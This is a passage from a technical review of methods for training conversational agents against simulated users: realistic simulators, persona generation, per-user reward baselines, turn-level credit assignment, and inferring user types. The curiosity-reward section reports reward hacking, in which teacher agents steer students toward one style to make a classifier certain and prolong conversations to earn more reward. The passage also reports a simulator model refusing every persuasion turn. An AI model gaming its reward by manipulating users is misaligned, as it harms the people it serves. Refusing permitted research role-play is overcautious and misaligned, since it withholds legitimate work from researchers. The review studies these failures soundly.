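Phan and colleagues then used MIMESIS to train a Qwen3-8B agent on five kinds of task, including travel planning, customer service and persuasion. They tested it on these and three new kinds, with nine simulators not used in training playing the user. Five were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and four were models that other researchers had trained to simulate people.

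| Training | Average score over nine simulators | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 16.08 | 19.84 |
| GRPO with GPT-5.5 | 26.10 | 24.51 | 27.59 |
| GRPO with MIMESIS | 29.54 | 27.21 | 31.10 |
| GRPO with MIMESIS, plus coaching | 31.09 | 29.72 | 32.53 |

Training with MIMESIS gave a higher score than training with GPT-5.5 for all nine simulators. The advantage averaged 3.4 points with the general-purpose models and 3.4 with the purpose-built simulators, so it does not seem to depend on MIMESIS resembling other purpose-built simulators. It was 4.25 points even with GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5.

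The averages are not the plain mean of the eight task scores, and they combine tasks with very different scales, including one with scores above 200. Ranking the agents separately on each task avoids this problem. Among five versions of the agent, the average rank was 3.42 after training with GPT-5.5, 2.15 with MIMESIS and 1.75 with MIMESIS and coaching.

The averages also hide a failure in persuasion, where the agent earns a reward for changing the simulated user's opinion. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user on all 672 turns examined, so every agent scored zero with it. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored below the untrained agent with all eight other simulators, although it had practised persuasion in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better than the untrained agent with four of these simulators, worse with three and equally well with one. Coaching raised the score above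 the untrained agent's with five simulators, but with Gemini 3.8 Flash the score fell from 32.94 before training to 13.89.

These tests leave out the training simulators, so they do not measure the generalisation gap. Phan and colleagues also have not tested the agents with people.

#### What the coach sees

GRPO gives the agent a numerical reward but no explanation of what the user disliked. Coached On-Policy Self-Distillation, the method behind the last row of the table, uses the simulator's private thoughts to provide that explanation. After a conversation, another language model acts as a coach. For each of the agent's replies, it reads the conversation so far, the reply, the simulated user's private thought about it, and the user's next message, then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better.

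In one example, the agent had to argue against compulsory climate reporting by companies but kept arguing for it. The simulated user agreed, but noted in its private thoughts that the agent was repeating itself. In a note, the coach recommended acknowledging that transparency is valuable, then asking whether the law needs to require it.

The agent doesn't write a new reply. Instead, a copy of it reads the note and calculates how likely each token of the original reply now seems. If $\pi_{\text{coached}}$ is the token's probability with the note and $\pi$ its probability without, the token receives the weight

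$$g = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{coached}}}{\pi}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $\beta$ is 5. Training then adds $-g \ln \pi$, averaged over tokens and multiplied by 0.01, to the ordinary GRPO loss. A token that becomes twice as likely with the note gets a weight of $32/33 \approx 0.97$. One that becomes half as likely gets $1/33 \approx 0.03$, and one that the note does not affect gets 0.5. The method therefore reinforces some tokens more than others but never directly discourages any.

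The agent uses the notes and thoughts only during training, so it can serve real people, whose thoughts it cannot read. Coaching raised the average score with all nine new simulators, by between 0.21 and 2.57 points, which suggests that it did not tie the agent more closely to the one simulator that produced the thoughts. But the thoughts are a model's guesses about what a user might think, and the coach cannot check them against a real person.

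### Persona Policies

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) presents Persona Policies, a method that adds instructions to the simulator's prompt. Unlike MIMESIS, it doesn't change the simulator's parameters. The instructions control only how the user communicates, so the task stays the same.

A Python program writes the simulated users' instructions. It asks a language model to propose a whole group of personas for a task, each with a different combination of traits, and then expands each one into detailed guidance. The researchers started with four traits: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. An evolutionary search then improved the program over up to 70 rounds. In each round, the simulated users talked to an agent, the researchers' software scored the conversations, and a language model rewrote parts of the code. Successful versions gave concrete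 directions, such as to answer only one of the agent's questions at a time.

#### Human likeness and coverage

The search summarises each conversation by 19 features of the user's messages, such as their length and how often the user objects. A classifier estimates from these features whether the user was a person or the default simulator, and this estimate is the score for human likeness.

This score alone would be easy to exploit. The program could write the same convincing persona ten times, or find an odd style that the classifier had never seen. Chopra and colleagues therefore add a score for coverage. Let $F$ be the features of the simulated users for one task and $H$ those of real people. The total mismatch is

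$$\text{err} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \min_{f \in F} \lVert h - f \rVert + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \min_{h \in H} \lVert f - h \rVert,$$

and coverage is $1 - \text{err}/(2d)$, or zero if that is negative, where $d$ is the average distance between two real people. The first term is large if some people have no similar persona, and the second is large if some personas resemble nobody. Suppose $d$ is 5, the average person is 3 away from the nearest persona, and the average persona is 2 away from the nearest person. Coverage is then $1 - 5/10 = 0.5$.

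On retail customer-service tasks, the search raised human likeness from 0.107 for the default simulator to 0.784, compared with 0.953 for real people. Coverage rose from 0.046 to 0.602, close to the 0.614 for small groups of real people. In a blind test, 16 people judged the customers in 87 conversations. They rated the new simulated users as human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the default simulator.

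The method needs recorded conversations from the same field, and its personas can be no more varied than the people in those recordings. It also did not improve every aspect of behaviour. In open-ended chat, the evolved personas matched how people disclose information less closely than the default simulator did, scoring 56.4 against 62.9.

#### Difficult users and live conversations

Chopra and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train an agent, built on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, to imitate simulated conversations that ended in success. They trained two versions on the same amount of data, one using only conversations with the default simulator and the other using a mixture that included the new personas.

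Neither version was trained with reinforcement learning, so neither could try new behaviour on the simulated users and discover how to exploit them. The experiment therefore tests whether conversations with the personas are good training examples, but not whether an agent trained with GRPO would find weaknesses in the personas.

The researchers tested both versions with four simulated users from an earlier stress test, who were sceptical, incoherent, impatient or confused. The version trained with the personas did 17% better than the other on retail tasks and 8% better on a mix of airline and retail tasks. These users were partly familiar, since scepticism was one of the four traits the search started with.

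In a live test, 36 people completed 239 chats without knowing which version they were talking to. Scripts would have made them behave unnaturally, so the website revealed the facts of each task gradually and offered suggestions that participants could ignore.

| | Default simulator only | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks completed** | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| **Participants thought the task was complete** | 56.0% | 62.6% |
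| **Unwanted actions** | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| **Tool calls per chat** | 7.93 | 4.98 |
| **Turns per chat** | 13.5 | 15.2 |

Chopra and colleagues report a 23% relative increase in completed tasks, or 6.9 percentage points. If each version had about half the chats, and the chats were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 6 points, so chance could easily explain it. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person completed six or seven chats on average. Unwanted actions fell by 8.4 points, with a standard error of about 4.5 points.

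Compared within each task, the version trained with personas had about twice the odds of success, while the overall percentages imply odds only about 1.4 times as high. The larger estimate depends on very small groups, because the 239 chats were spread over 30 tasks, which leaves only about eight chats per task across both versions.

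## Changing how credit is assigned during training

Even with realistic simulated users, an agent can learn the wrong behaviour if the training algorithm doesn't account for differences in how users score. Some people rate nearly everything highly, while others give almost nothing a high rating. GRPO evaluates a rollout by comparing its reward with an average, so the evaluation depends on which users' rewards are included in that average.

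### One baseline for a generous user and a strict one

Suppose a generous user scores two rollouts 0.8 and 0.9, and a strict user scores two others 0.2 and 0.3. If all four are in one group, the mean score is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.30.

| User | Reward | Advantage with a shared baseline | Advantage with a baseline per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | 0.8 | +0.82 | −1 |
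| **Generous** | 0.9 | +1.15 | +1 |
| **Strict** | 0.2 | −1.15 | −1 |
| **Strict** | 0.3 | −0.82 | +1 |

With the shared baseline, both of the strict user's rollouts look bad and both of the generous user's look good, even though one rollout in each pair suited its user better.

A shared baseline does less damage than the table suggests. If a batch includes both possible replies to the strict user, the update discourages the worse one more, so the better one still becomes more likely. If the batch includes only the better reply, the update makes that reply less likely, but these errors cancel out over many rollouts. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) proves that a baseline can take account of outside conditions, such as a user's strictness, without biasing the average update. Ignoring those conditions leaves the updates noisy. A shared baseline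 therefore mostly makes learning slower and less reliable, without consistently pushing it in the wrong direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a separate choice. If the generous user's scores were 0.5 and 0.9, a shared standard deviation would give the difference between them four times the weight of the strict user's difference of 0.1. Separate standard deviations would give the two differences equal weight. Neither choice is simply correct, because a shared standard deviation counts every point of reward equally and separate ones count every user equally.

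GRPO can also misjudge credit when a group contains only one user. Suppose the agent succeeds with a strict user 10% of the time, and each group has four rollouts. GRPO learns only from groups with both successes and failures, and the mean reward of such a group is at least 0.25. A success, with a reward of 1, therefore exceeds the group's mean by at most 0.75, although it exceeds the true mean by 0.9. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, in these mixed groups, GRPO generally gives too little credit for successes on hard prompts and too little blame for failures on easy ones.

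### When GRPO mixes users

Ordinary GRPO compares rollouts of the same prompt. If the prompt identifies the user, or the simulator keeps one script for the whole group, all the rewards in a group come from one user and the problem in the table does not arise. In the coding experiment by Sun and colleagues, each task appeared once with each of the twelve training preferences and once with a precise request, so the groups of eight rollouts probably never mixed preferences.

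Different users are mixed in one group if the training software picks a new simulated user for each rollout of a task, or if the algorithm averages rewards over a whole batch. RePAIR, Park and colleagues' method for phone apps, mixes two users on purpose to learn from the difference between them, and a separate baseline for each user would remove that difference. A developer should therefore check how the software forms groups before adopting a remedy for mixed ones.

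### Baselines from past rewards

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, replace the group's mean and standard deviation with running values for everyone who has similar preferences. In their method, P-GRPO, the advantage of a rollout with reward $R$ for preference group $p$ is

$$A = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p},$$

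where $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards so far for that preference group. Suppose strict users have averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and four new rollouts all earn 0.3. GRPO learns nothing from four equal rewards, whereas P-GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.

The researchers also argue that GRPO gives too little weight to users who are very easy or very hard to please. At a pass rate of $q$, the average size of GRPO's advantage is $2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.6 at pass rates of 10% and 90%, and 1 at 50%. But P-GRPO gives the same values if $\mu_p = q$ and $\sigma_p = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so in that case it does not correct the imbalance.

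P-GRPO raised a model's accuracy at picking the next film a person watched from 71.9% to 75.7%. A single running baseline for everyone reached 73.0%, and P-GRPO with randomly assigned preference groups reached 72.0%, so most of the gain depended on grouping similar people. Wang and colleagues also report a smaller gain for the same task, from 63.8% to 65.8%. The experiment used recorded viewing histories and involved no conversation, and Wang and colleagues do not state whether the test included people from the training data.

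### PARPO

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, keep a history for each individual user and apply it only to the part of the reward that depends on taste. In their example, two users ask for a one-day trip in Tokyo, and one would like museums while the other would like anime. Both need a workable plan, but the best plan for one is not the best for the other. The method, Personalized Anchor Reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization (PARPO), works as follows:

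1. Run several rollouts of the same request. Give each one a reward $R_{\text{base}}$ for general quality and a reward $R_{\text{pers}}$ for how well it suits the user.
2. Calculate the general advantage $A^{\text{base}}$ from $R_{\text{base}}$ as in ordinary GRPO.
3. Update the user's anchor, which consists of a running mean $m_u$ and variance $v_u$ of that user's personal rewards. The new mean is $\rho m_u + (1-\rho)\bar{R}_{\text{pers}}$, where $\bar{R}_{\text{pers}}$ is the latest average and $\rho$ sets how slowly the anchor changes. The variance follows the same rule.
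4. Set the personal baseline to the group's mean personal reward or to a minimum based on the anchor, whichever is higher:

$$b = \max\big(\bar{R}_{\text{pers}},\; m_u - \gamma\sqrt{v_u}\big).$$

5. Calculate the personal advantage, $A^{\text{pers}} = (R_{\text{pers}} - b)/\sqrt{v_u}$.
6. Add the two advantages with fixed weights and update the policy as usual.

Suppose the strict user's anchor has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and $\gamma$ is 1. The minimum baseline is then 0.20. Leaving aside the small update in step 3, three possible groups of two rollouts give these results:

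| Personal rewards | Group mean | PARPO baseline | PARPO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −3 and −1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0.35 and 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

In the second row, GRPO, unlike PARPO, reinforces a rollout that was poor by this user's usual standard. The anchor can only stop the baseline from falling too low, because the formula takes the higher of two values. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite effect, writing that the anchor stops the baseline from drifting too far above the user's usual reward. When a group does about as well as usual or better, the anchor affects only the scale of the personal advantage.

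#### The bound on baseline error

The paper also limits how far the personal advantage can be from its true value, which is the advantage calculated with the user's real average. For user $u$, the error is at most

$$\frac{\delta_u + \epsilon_u}{\sigma_u + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\delta_u$ is the largest possible difference between the anchor's mean and the user's real average, $\epsilon_u$ is the margin subtracted from the anchor, $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the user's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the strict user's anchor is within 0.02 of the real average and the margin is 0.05, the error is at most $0.07/0.05 = 1.4$. A shared baseline of 0.55 would be 0.30 too high, an error of 6 on the same scale. The anchor's bound of 1.4 is much lower, but it is still larger than the magnitude of this user's correct advantages, which are −1 and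 +1.

The proof covers a simpler method in which the baseline uses only the anchor, not the group's mean. It also assumes the anchor is close to the user's average for the particular request. But PARPO stores one anchor per user for all requests, so $\delta_u$ has to cover the difference between that user's easy and hard tasks. $\delta_u$ also grows when the agent improves faster than the anchor can follow.

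The comparison with GRPO assumes an average across users, but every prompt in the paper's main benchmark includes the user's profile, so each ordinary GRPO group would contain only one user. The bound applies to errors in the learning signal from a known user, so it does not limit the generalisation gap.

#### Experiments with sixteen familiar users

The main benchmark, ETAPP, tests a personal assistant that uses tools such as a calendar, email and online shopping for 16 artificial users. A language model scores how well the assistant carries out the task, suits the user and anticipates needs, and the total is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The complete system also includes a memory of useful skills and a learned model of preferences. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.771, against 0.673 for GRPO and 0.741 for SkillRL, the best of the other methods.

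Removing one part at a time gives a better idea of what PARPO contributes:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.771 |
| Separate rewards, no anchor | 0.725 |
| GRPO instead of PARPO | 0.723 |
| No skill memory | 0.701 |

Separating the rewards without an anchor added almost nothing to GRPO, so nearly all of PARPO's benefit came from the anchor. The paper reports no variation between training runs for these versions, which makes it hard to judge how reliable a difference of 0.046 is. In a blind comparison on 20 tasks, 15 human experts preferred the complete system to SkillRL and to two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

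Every test user in ETAPP-Hard, the harder version of the benchmark, also appeared in training. The researchers paired each of 200 requests with all 16 users, shuffled the 3,200 pairs, and used 90% for training and 10% for testing. Each user therefore has about 180 training examples and 20 test examples, and nearly every test request also appears in training with another user. The ordinary version of ETAPP has the same 16 users. For a third benchmark, which involves merchants on a Chinese e-commerce site, the researchers don't report splitting the data by merchant. These experiments therefore provide no evidence about the generalisation gap.

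#### A new user's anchor

When a new user joins during training, PARPO sets the anchor to the mean and variance of that user's first batch of personal rewards. For a single group, the baseline is then the group's own mean, as in GRPO, so the anchor does not affect the baseline until the user has some history. If the first rewards are all equal, the stored variance starts at one millionth, and a small difference in rewards soon afterwards can produce a very large advantage. P-GRPO reduces this risk with a warm-up period.

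A new user has no anchor after deployment, and the agent doesn't need one because it no longer calculates advantages. Anchors could help this user only if they led the shared policy to learn something from the training users that also works for others. Testing this would require training with some of the 16 users and holding out the rest.

### STAGPO

Even with a baseline for each user, GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage, which is a problem in long conversations. A question that kept the task from failing gets the same credit as a search that failed for the third time.

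In Bao and colleagues' experiments with partly inaudible customers, credit for single turns mattered because a question was far more useful at some moments than at others. Making the agent ask for a repeat once, at the right point, recovered 41% of the gain from restoring the lost reply, or 25% after the researchers excluded cases with faulty labels. Making it ask whenever something was inaudible recovered only 12%. A bonus for asking about missing information did not help.

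Their method, State-Grouped Policy Optimization (STAGPO), compares turns from different rollouts that have reached the same situation:

1. Before each action, the agent writes a short record that the user does not see. It lists what the task needs, what the user has not yet provided, and how the agent is trying to fill the gap, including its last three tool calls.
2. A program reduces the record to a key. For a booking, the key contains the kind of booking, the next action, which details are known and the result of the last tool call. It leaves out the details themselves, so a table for two and a table for six can have the same key.
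3. Turns from the same task with the same key form a group, provided they come from at least three of the eight rollouts.
4. Each turn receives a discounted return, $G_t = 0.95^{\,T-t}R$, where $R$ is the rollout's reward, $t$ is the turn's number and $T$ is the last turn. Success counts for slightly less the longer it takes.
5. The turn's own advantage is its return minus the group's mean return $\bar{G}$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for the whole task and limited to between −3 and 3. STAGPO adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

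$$A_t = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{G_t - \bar{G}}{\sigma},\, -3,\, 3\right).$$

Turns that do not belong to a group keep the ordinary advantage. The following example is based on one that the researchers constructed. Half of the eight rollouts succeed, so $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the GRPO advantages are +1 and −1. Three rollouts reach a point where the restaurant booking lacks only a day:

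| What the agent does | Return | Turn's own advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day, succeeds 3 turns later | 0.857 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Asks for the day, succeeds 5 turns later | 0.774 | +0.46 | +1.46 |
| Books without the day and fails | 0 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

The record does not have to be accurate. If the agent makes the same mistake in three rollouts, the turns still end up in the same group. In an earlier experiment, rewarding accurate records lowered the training reward because accuracy was almost unrelated to success within a group.

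#### When training and test users differ

Bao and colleagues tested the agents on new booking tasks in ToolWOZ. Before STAGPO training, they fine-tuned each model on 33 of its own successful conversations. They mainly compared these agents with GRPO agents that had no supervised fine-tuning, but the paper's full list of training runs also includes GRPO agents that did. All of the strong users' sentences are audible, while about 40% of the weak users' sentences are lost.

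| Model | Trained with | Tested with | GRPO | GRPO, supervised start | STAGPO, supervised start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Weak users | Weak users | 72.0 | 62.5 | 76.8 |
| 2B | Weak users | 20% of sentences lost | 74.3 | 69.7 | 81.5 |
| 2B | Weak users | Strong users | 78.7 | 70.5 | 84.1 |
| 2B | Strong users | Weak users | 63.7 | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| 4B | Weak users | Weak users | 74.8 | 77.2 | 81.5 |
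| 4B | Weak users | 20% of sentences lost | 80.5 | 82.4 | 85.2 |
| 4B | Weak users | Strong users | 85.9 | 85.6 | 87.1 |
| 4B | Strong users | Weak users | 74.6 | 80.6 | 80.8 |

STAGPO has the highest score in every row. With the smaller model, it clearly outperforms GRPO even when both have the supervised start. With the larger model, its lead in the last row is 6.2 points over GRPO without that start, but only 0.2 over GRPO with it. All results for the larger model come from single training runs.

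The agents trained with weak users had not encountered the 20% masking rate, but it is an easy test of generalisation because it lies between the training rate and no masking. The masking program also removes only sentences that it would remove at 40%. All the customers use the same simulator, so the experiment varies how much of the customers' input reaches the agent while keeping the type of customer fixed.

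For agents trained with strong users and tested with weak ones, STAGPO's corrected gap is 1.1 points with the smaller model and −1.0 with the larger, compared with 2.9 and 2.6 for GRPO without the supervised start. These differences are too small to distinguish from noise, so STAGPO's main benefit is a higher score with both kinds of user.

On τ²-bench, the smaller STAGPO agent scored 40.6% with weak users after training with them, compared with 24.0% for GRPO and 39.6% for GRPO with the supervised start. STAGPO's 1.0-point lead over the latter is hard to interpret because STAGPO also received partial credit for unfinished tasks on this benchmark.

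#### The part played by the supervised start

Without the supervised start, the smaller STAGPO agent scored 67.1% with weak users on ToolWOZ, below GRPO's 72.0%. The supervised start raised STAGPO's score by 9.7 points and lowered GRPO's by 9.5.

The fine-tuning conversations contained no written records, but they seem to have made the agent's behaviour more uniform, so different rollouts produced matching keys more often. With the supervised start, the share of turns in a group rose from 30% early in training to 48% at the end. Without it, the share fell from 24% to 19%, so STAGPO had fewer turns to compare. The researchers suggest that GRPO did worse because it had less variety to explore and reinforced repeated tool calls along with the rest of a successful conversation.

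A GRPO agent with the same supervised start as STAGPO wrote the record but did not use it for grouping. It scored 60.1%, compared with 76.8% for STAGPO, so the written record alone does not explain STAGPO's higher score.

### Biased signals and poor credit for single turns

PARPO could help when the training software mixes users whose reward scales differ, or when every rollout for a user is unusually poor. It gives all turns in a rollout the same credit, so it cannot identify the one question that made a conversation succeed. STAGPO can identify that question. It also compares turns only within one task, so a strict user's rewards do not get mixed with a generous user's. But STAGPO's key records booking details and tool results, not preferences. To use it for Yining, the student who wants somebody to listen, a developer would have to design a key that records what the agent has learned about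 her wishes. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that each new domain needs its own key.

Both methods train the agent only on rewards from training users, so neither rewards it for learning to handle users for whom a familiar shortcut fails. STAGPO may even strengthen the shortcut. If a cue in the first message works for every training user, guessing from it finishes one turn sooner than asking a question, so asking gets a 5% lower return even if the question carries no penalty. STAGPO would therefore favour the guess, whereas ordinary GRPO would score the two equally.

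## Learning about the user during the interaction

More varied training users, more realistic simulators and better credit assignment all prepare an agent before it meets anyone new, but no training set can include everybody. An agent can instead learn to find out what kind of person it is serving. HyperHarness does this from a new user's history. When there is little or no history, the agent has to rely on the conversation itself or on a few choices the user makes.

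### Updating a belief about the user

The standard way to combine such evidence is Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a list of user types and a probability for each, $b_t(u)$. After it sends message $a_t$ and sees the reply $m_{t+1}$, it updates them:

$$b_{t+1}(u) = \frac{b_t(u)\, P(m_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, u)}{\sum_{v} b_t(v)\, P(m_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, v)},$$

where $h_t$ is the conversation so far and the sum covers every type $v$ on the list. Each type gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the reply. For example, suppose the list has two types, people who want advice and people who want somebody to listen. When the agent offers a suggestion, advice-seekers reply curtly 30% of the time and the others 80%. From even odds, one curt reply raises the probability that this person wants a listener to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. A second raises it to 88%.

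The rule fails when the user's true type is missing from the list, because it can only divide the probability among the listed types. For example, a user who wants to be distracted, which is not a listed type, might reply curtly to 60% of suggestions. After ten suggestions and six curt replies, the agent assigns a 71% probability to the user wanting a listener. After fifty suggestions and thirty curt replies, it assigns 99%. As evidence accumulates, the probability concentrates on whichever listed type predicts the replies least badly, even though that type is wrong.

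Adding a catch-all "unknown" type helps a little. If the agent assumes this type replies curtly half the time, and starts with equal probabilities for all types, then after the ten replies it assigns 62% to "unknown" and 27% to "wants a listener". The agent still doesn't know what the person wants, but it has a reason to ask an open question before acting on its guess.

### The curiosity reward

An agent also needs a reason to gather this evidence. If the only reward comes at the end of a conversation, training gives little indication of which early question helped. Wan and colleagues therefore pay the agent for each turn that improves a prediction of the user's type. In their main experiment, the agent is a teacher and the user is a simulated student:

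1. The software randomly gives the student one of two learning styles, stories or hands-on activities.
2. The teacher writes a message, and a small language model, Gemma 2B, writes the student's reply.
3. A larger model, Gemma 7B, reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability of each style. Its parameters stay fixed throughout training.
4. The turn earns the increase in the probability of the true style $u^*$:

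$$r_t = p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*).$$

5. The software multiplies this by 9 and adds it to the ordinary reward, which a separate model gives for the quality of the conversation.

The teacher never sees the true style. An invented conversation shows why the reward uses the increase in probability and not the probability itself:

| What the teacher does | Probability of the true style | Reward for the increase | Reward for the level above chance |
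|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces the topic | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks how the student likes to learn | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Begins a story | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Continues the story | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 |

Under the last column, every further turn earns another 0.45, so the agent gains by keeping the conversation going. Wan and colleagues trained agents this way, and the agents did prolong their conversations.

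The researchers also cite a theorem that a bonus of the form $\gamma\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$, where $\phi$ is any function of the belief and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, leaves the best policy unchanged. If so, the bonus only makes that policy easier to learn. But the theorem assumes that the conversation never ends. When a conversation does end, the increases add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so a teacher who identifies the student earns more in total, and the best policy can change. I think it did here, because the ordinary reward does not depend on learning style, and a teacher that maximised it alone would have had no reason to adapt.

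#### Results with two kinds of student

Gemini 1.5 Pro compared conversations in pairs. These are the percentages in which it preferred the agent with an extra reward to the agent without one:

| Extra reward | Adapts to the student, average | Students who like stories | Students who like activities | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in probability | 75.25 | 94 | 56.5 | 40.25 |
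| Increase in log probability | 74 | 94.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| Level of probability | 63 | 66.5 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Classifier's certainty | 48.25 | 0.5 | 96 | 64.75 |

Most of the gain came from students who like stories, probably because the agent without an extra reward already favoured activities. Rewarding the increase in probability lowered the judge's rating of the teaching itself, but the logarithmic version of the reward did not.

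The agent in the last row received a higher reward when the classifier was certain, whether or not the classifier was right. In one conversation, a student said they loved stories, and the teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning "too" and proposed experiments. The student then agreed that they learned best by doing things. The agent had learned to steer every student towards one style, which was easier than discovering which style each preferred.

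Wan and colleagues did not hold out any user types. Training and testing used the same two styles, played by the same simulator, and the classifier chose only between those two. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can teach an agent to ask a useful question, but it doesn't measure the generalisation gap.

The second task, exercise recommendation, has more varied users. Each user has 20 attributes, five of which determine the best of eight recommendations, such as a team sport or yoga at home. A scripted agent asks first about injuries, then about preferences for indoor or outdoor activity, and chooses later questions based on the answers. It found the right recommendation 88% of the time. This shows that a few well-chosen questions are enough for the task, but the scripted agent was not trained, so its result is not evidence for the curiosity reward.

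### Representing people by what they do next

The curiosity reward needs a list of types and a label for each training user. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) avoids both with a method called PALM. The simulated robot helps people with limited use of their arms. In one task it scratches an itch whose position it can't observe, so it has to infer the position from how the person moves.

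A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, reads the last four time steps of the interaction and compresses them into four numbers, $z$. A second network uses $z$ to predict the person's next movement, and the robot's policy uses $z$ to choose its own. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat a^{H} - a^{H} \rVert^2 + c\, D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $a^H$ is the person's actual movement and $\hat a^H$ the predicted one. The second term, with weight $c$, keeps the values of $z$ close to a normal distribution, so that similar people receive similar values. The robot's policy learns at the same time, by reinforcement learning and by imitating expert robots.

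With a new person, the robot can keep training both networks on the movements it observes. This training doesn't require rewards, which aren't available for a new person. Earlier methods that learned to predict rewards can't adapt this way.

#### People outside the training range

He and colleagues deliberately tested PALM on people unlike those in training. In a simple reaching task, each person has a hidden target on a circle and pushes against the robot in a direction that depends on the target. The 36 training people had targets in three-quarters of the circle, and the 12 new people had targets in the remaining quarter. For the itching task, they divided the arm into four areas and kept one for testing. The table compares PALM with a recurrent network that chooses the robot's actions without learning to predict the person. The scores are relative to an ideal policy's reward.

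| Task | PALM, training people | PALM, new people | Plain network, training people | Plain network, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Itches anywhere in the areas | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| The same, with three activity levels | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

PALM did better with new people in every task. In the second row, the plain network scored higher than PALM in training but only about half as high in the test, so anyone choosing by training score would have picked the wrong one. PALM still lost nearly half its reward with new people in the reaching task. He et al. report that further training on the new people's movements improved its performance in that task.

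The learned values of $z$ help explain the result. In the reaching task, they form a ring that matches the circle of targets, with a gap where the training data had no targets. PALM places many of the new people in that gap. A competing method that learned from identity labels didn't recover the ring, and neither did methods that predicted rewards.

All these people are simulated, and the new people differ from the training ones only in where the target or itch is. He et al. expect PALM to work best near its training population and warn that it has no safe fallback for a person who behaves adversarially. A conversational agent could learn a similar representation by predicting the user's next message, though one person's replies can vary far more than their arm movements.

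### LoRe and personal rewards

A reward model fitted to an individual learns what that person wants, rather than predicting what they will do. It supplies the reward during training and can later choose among the agent's draft responses.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the same kind of weighted sum as Barreto and colleagues, and likewise fit only the weights for a new user. Their model predicts that user $i$ prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

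$$\sigma\big(w_i \cdot R(x,y) - w_i \cdot R(x,y')\big),$$

where $R$ gives each response to prompt $x$ a score on every shared component, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In LoRe, the weights $w_i$ can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Here is an invented case with two components, detail and warmth. Let $w$ be the weight on detail, so warmth has weight $1-w$.

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
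| **First pair, chosen** | 3 | 0 |
| **First pair, rejected** | 0 | 2 |
| **Second pair, chosen** | 0 | 2 |
| **Second pair, rejected** | 1 | 0 |

The first choice has probability $\sigma(5w-2)$, which is highest at $w = 1$. After one comparison, LoRe would therefore put all of this person's weight on detail. The second choice has probability $\sigma(2-3w)$, and the product of the two is highest at about $w = 0.6$. Now take a new pair, with scores of (2, 1) and (1, 3). At $w = 1$, the model gives the first response a 73% probability of being preferred. At $w = 0.6$, it gives the second response 55%, so one more comparison reverses the prediction.

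#### An advantage that later tests did not reproduce

The most demanding test uses PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the replies. Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on data from 643 people and tested it on 643 others, with about four examples per person. LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of choices in both groups. A model that made the same predictions for everyone was correct on 64.0% of choices for training users and 61.0% for held-out users.

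Two later studies reran LoRe on PRISM while testing methods of their own: Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, and Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. These are the accuracies for held-out users:

| Study | Not personalised | LoRe | The study's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|
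| Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 71.0 | (LoRe) |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

In both reruns, LoRe did slightly worse than no personalisation. Lee and colleagues used a different and much smaller language model, which may explain some of the difference, but Cai and colleagues followed the original set-up closely. The 10-point advantage is therefore weak evidence that LoRe helps new users.

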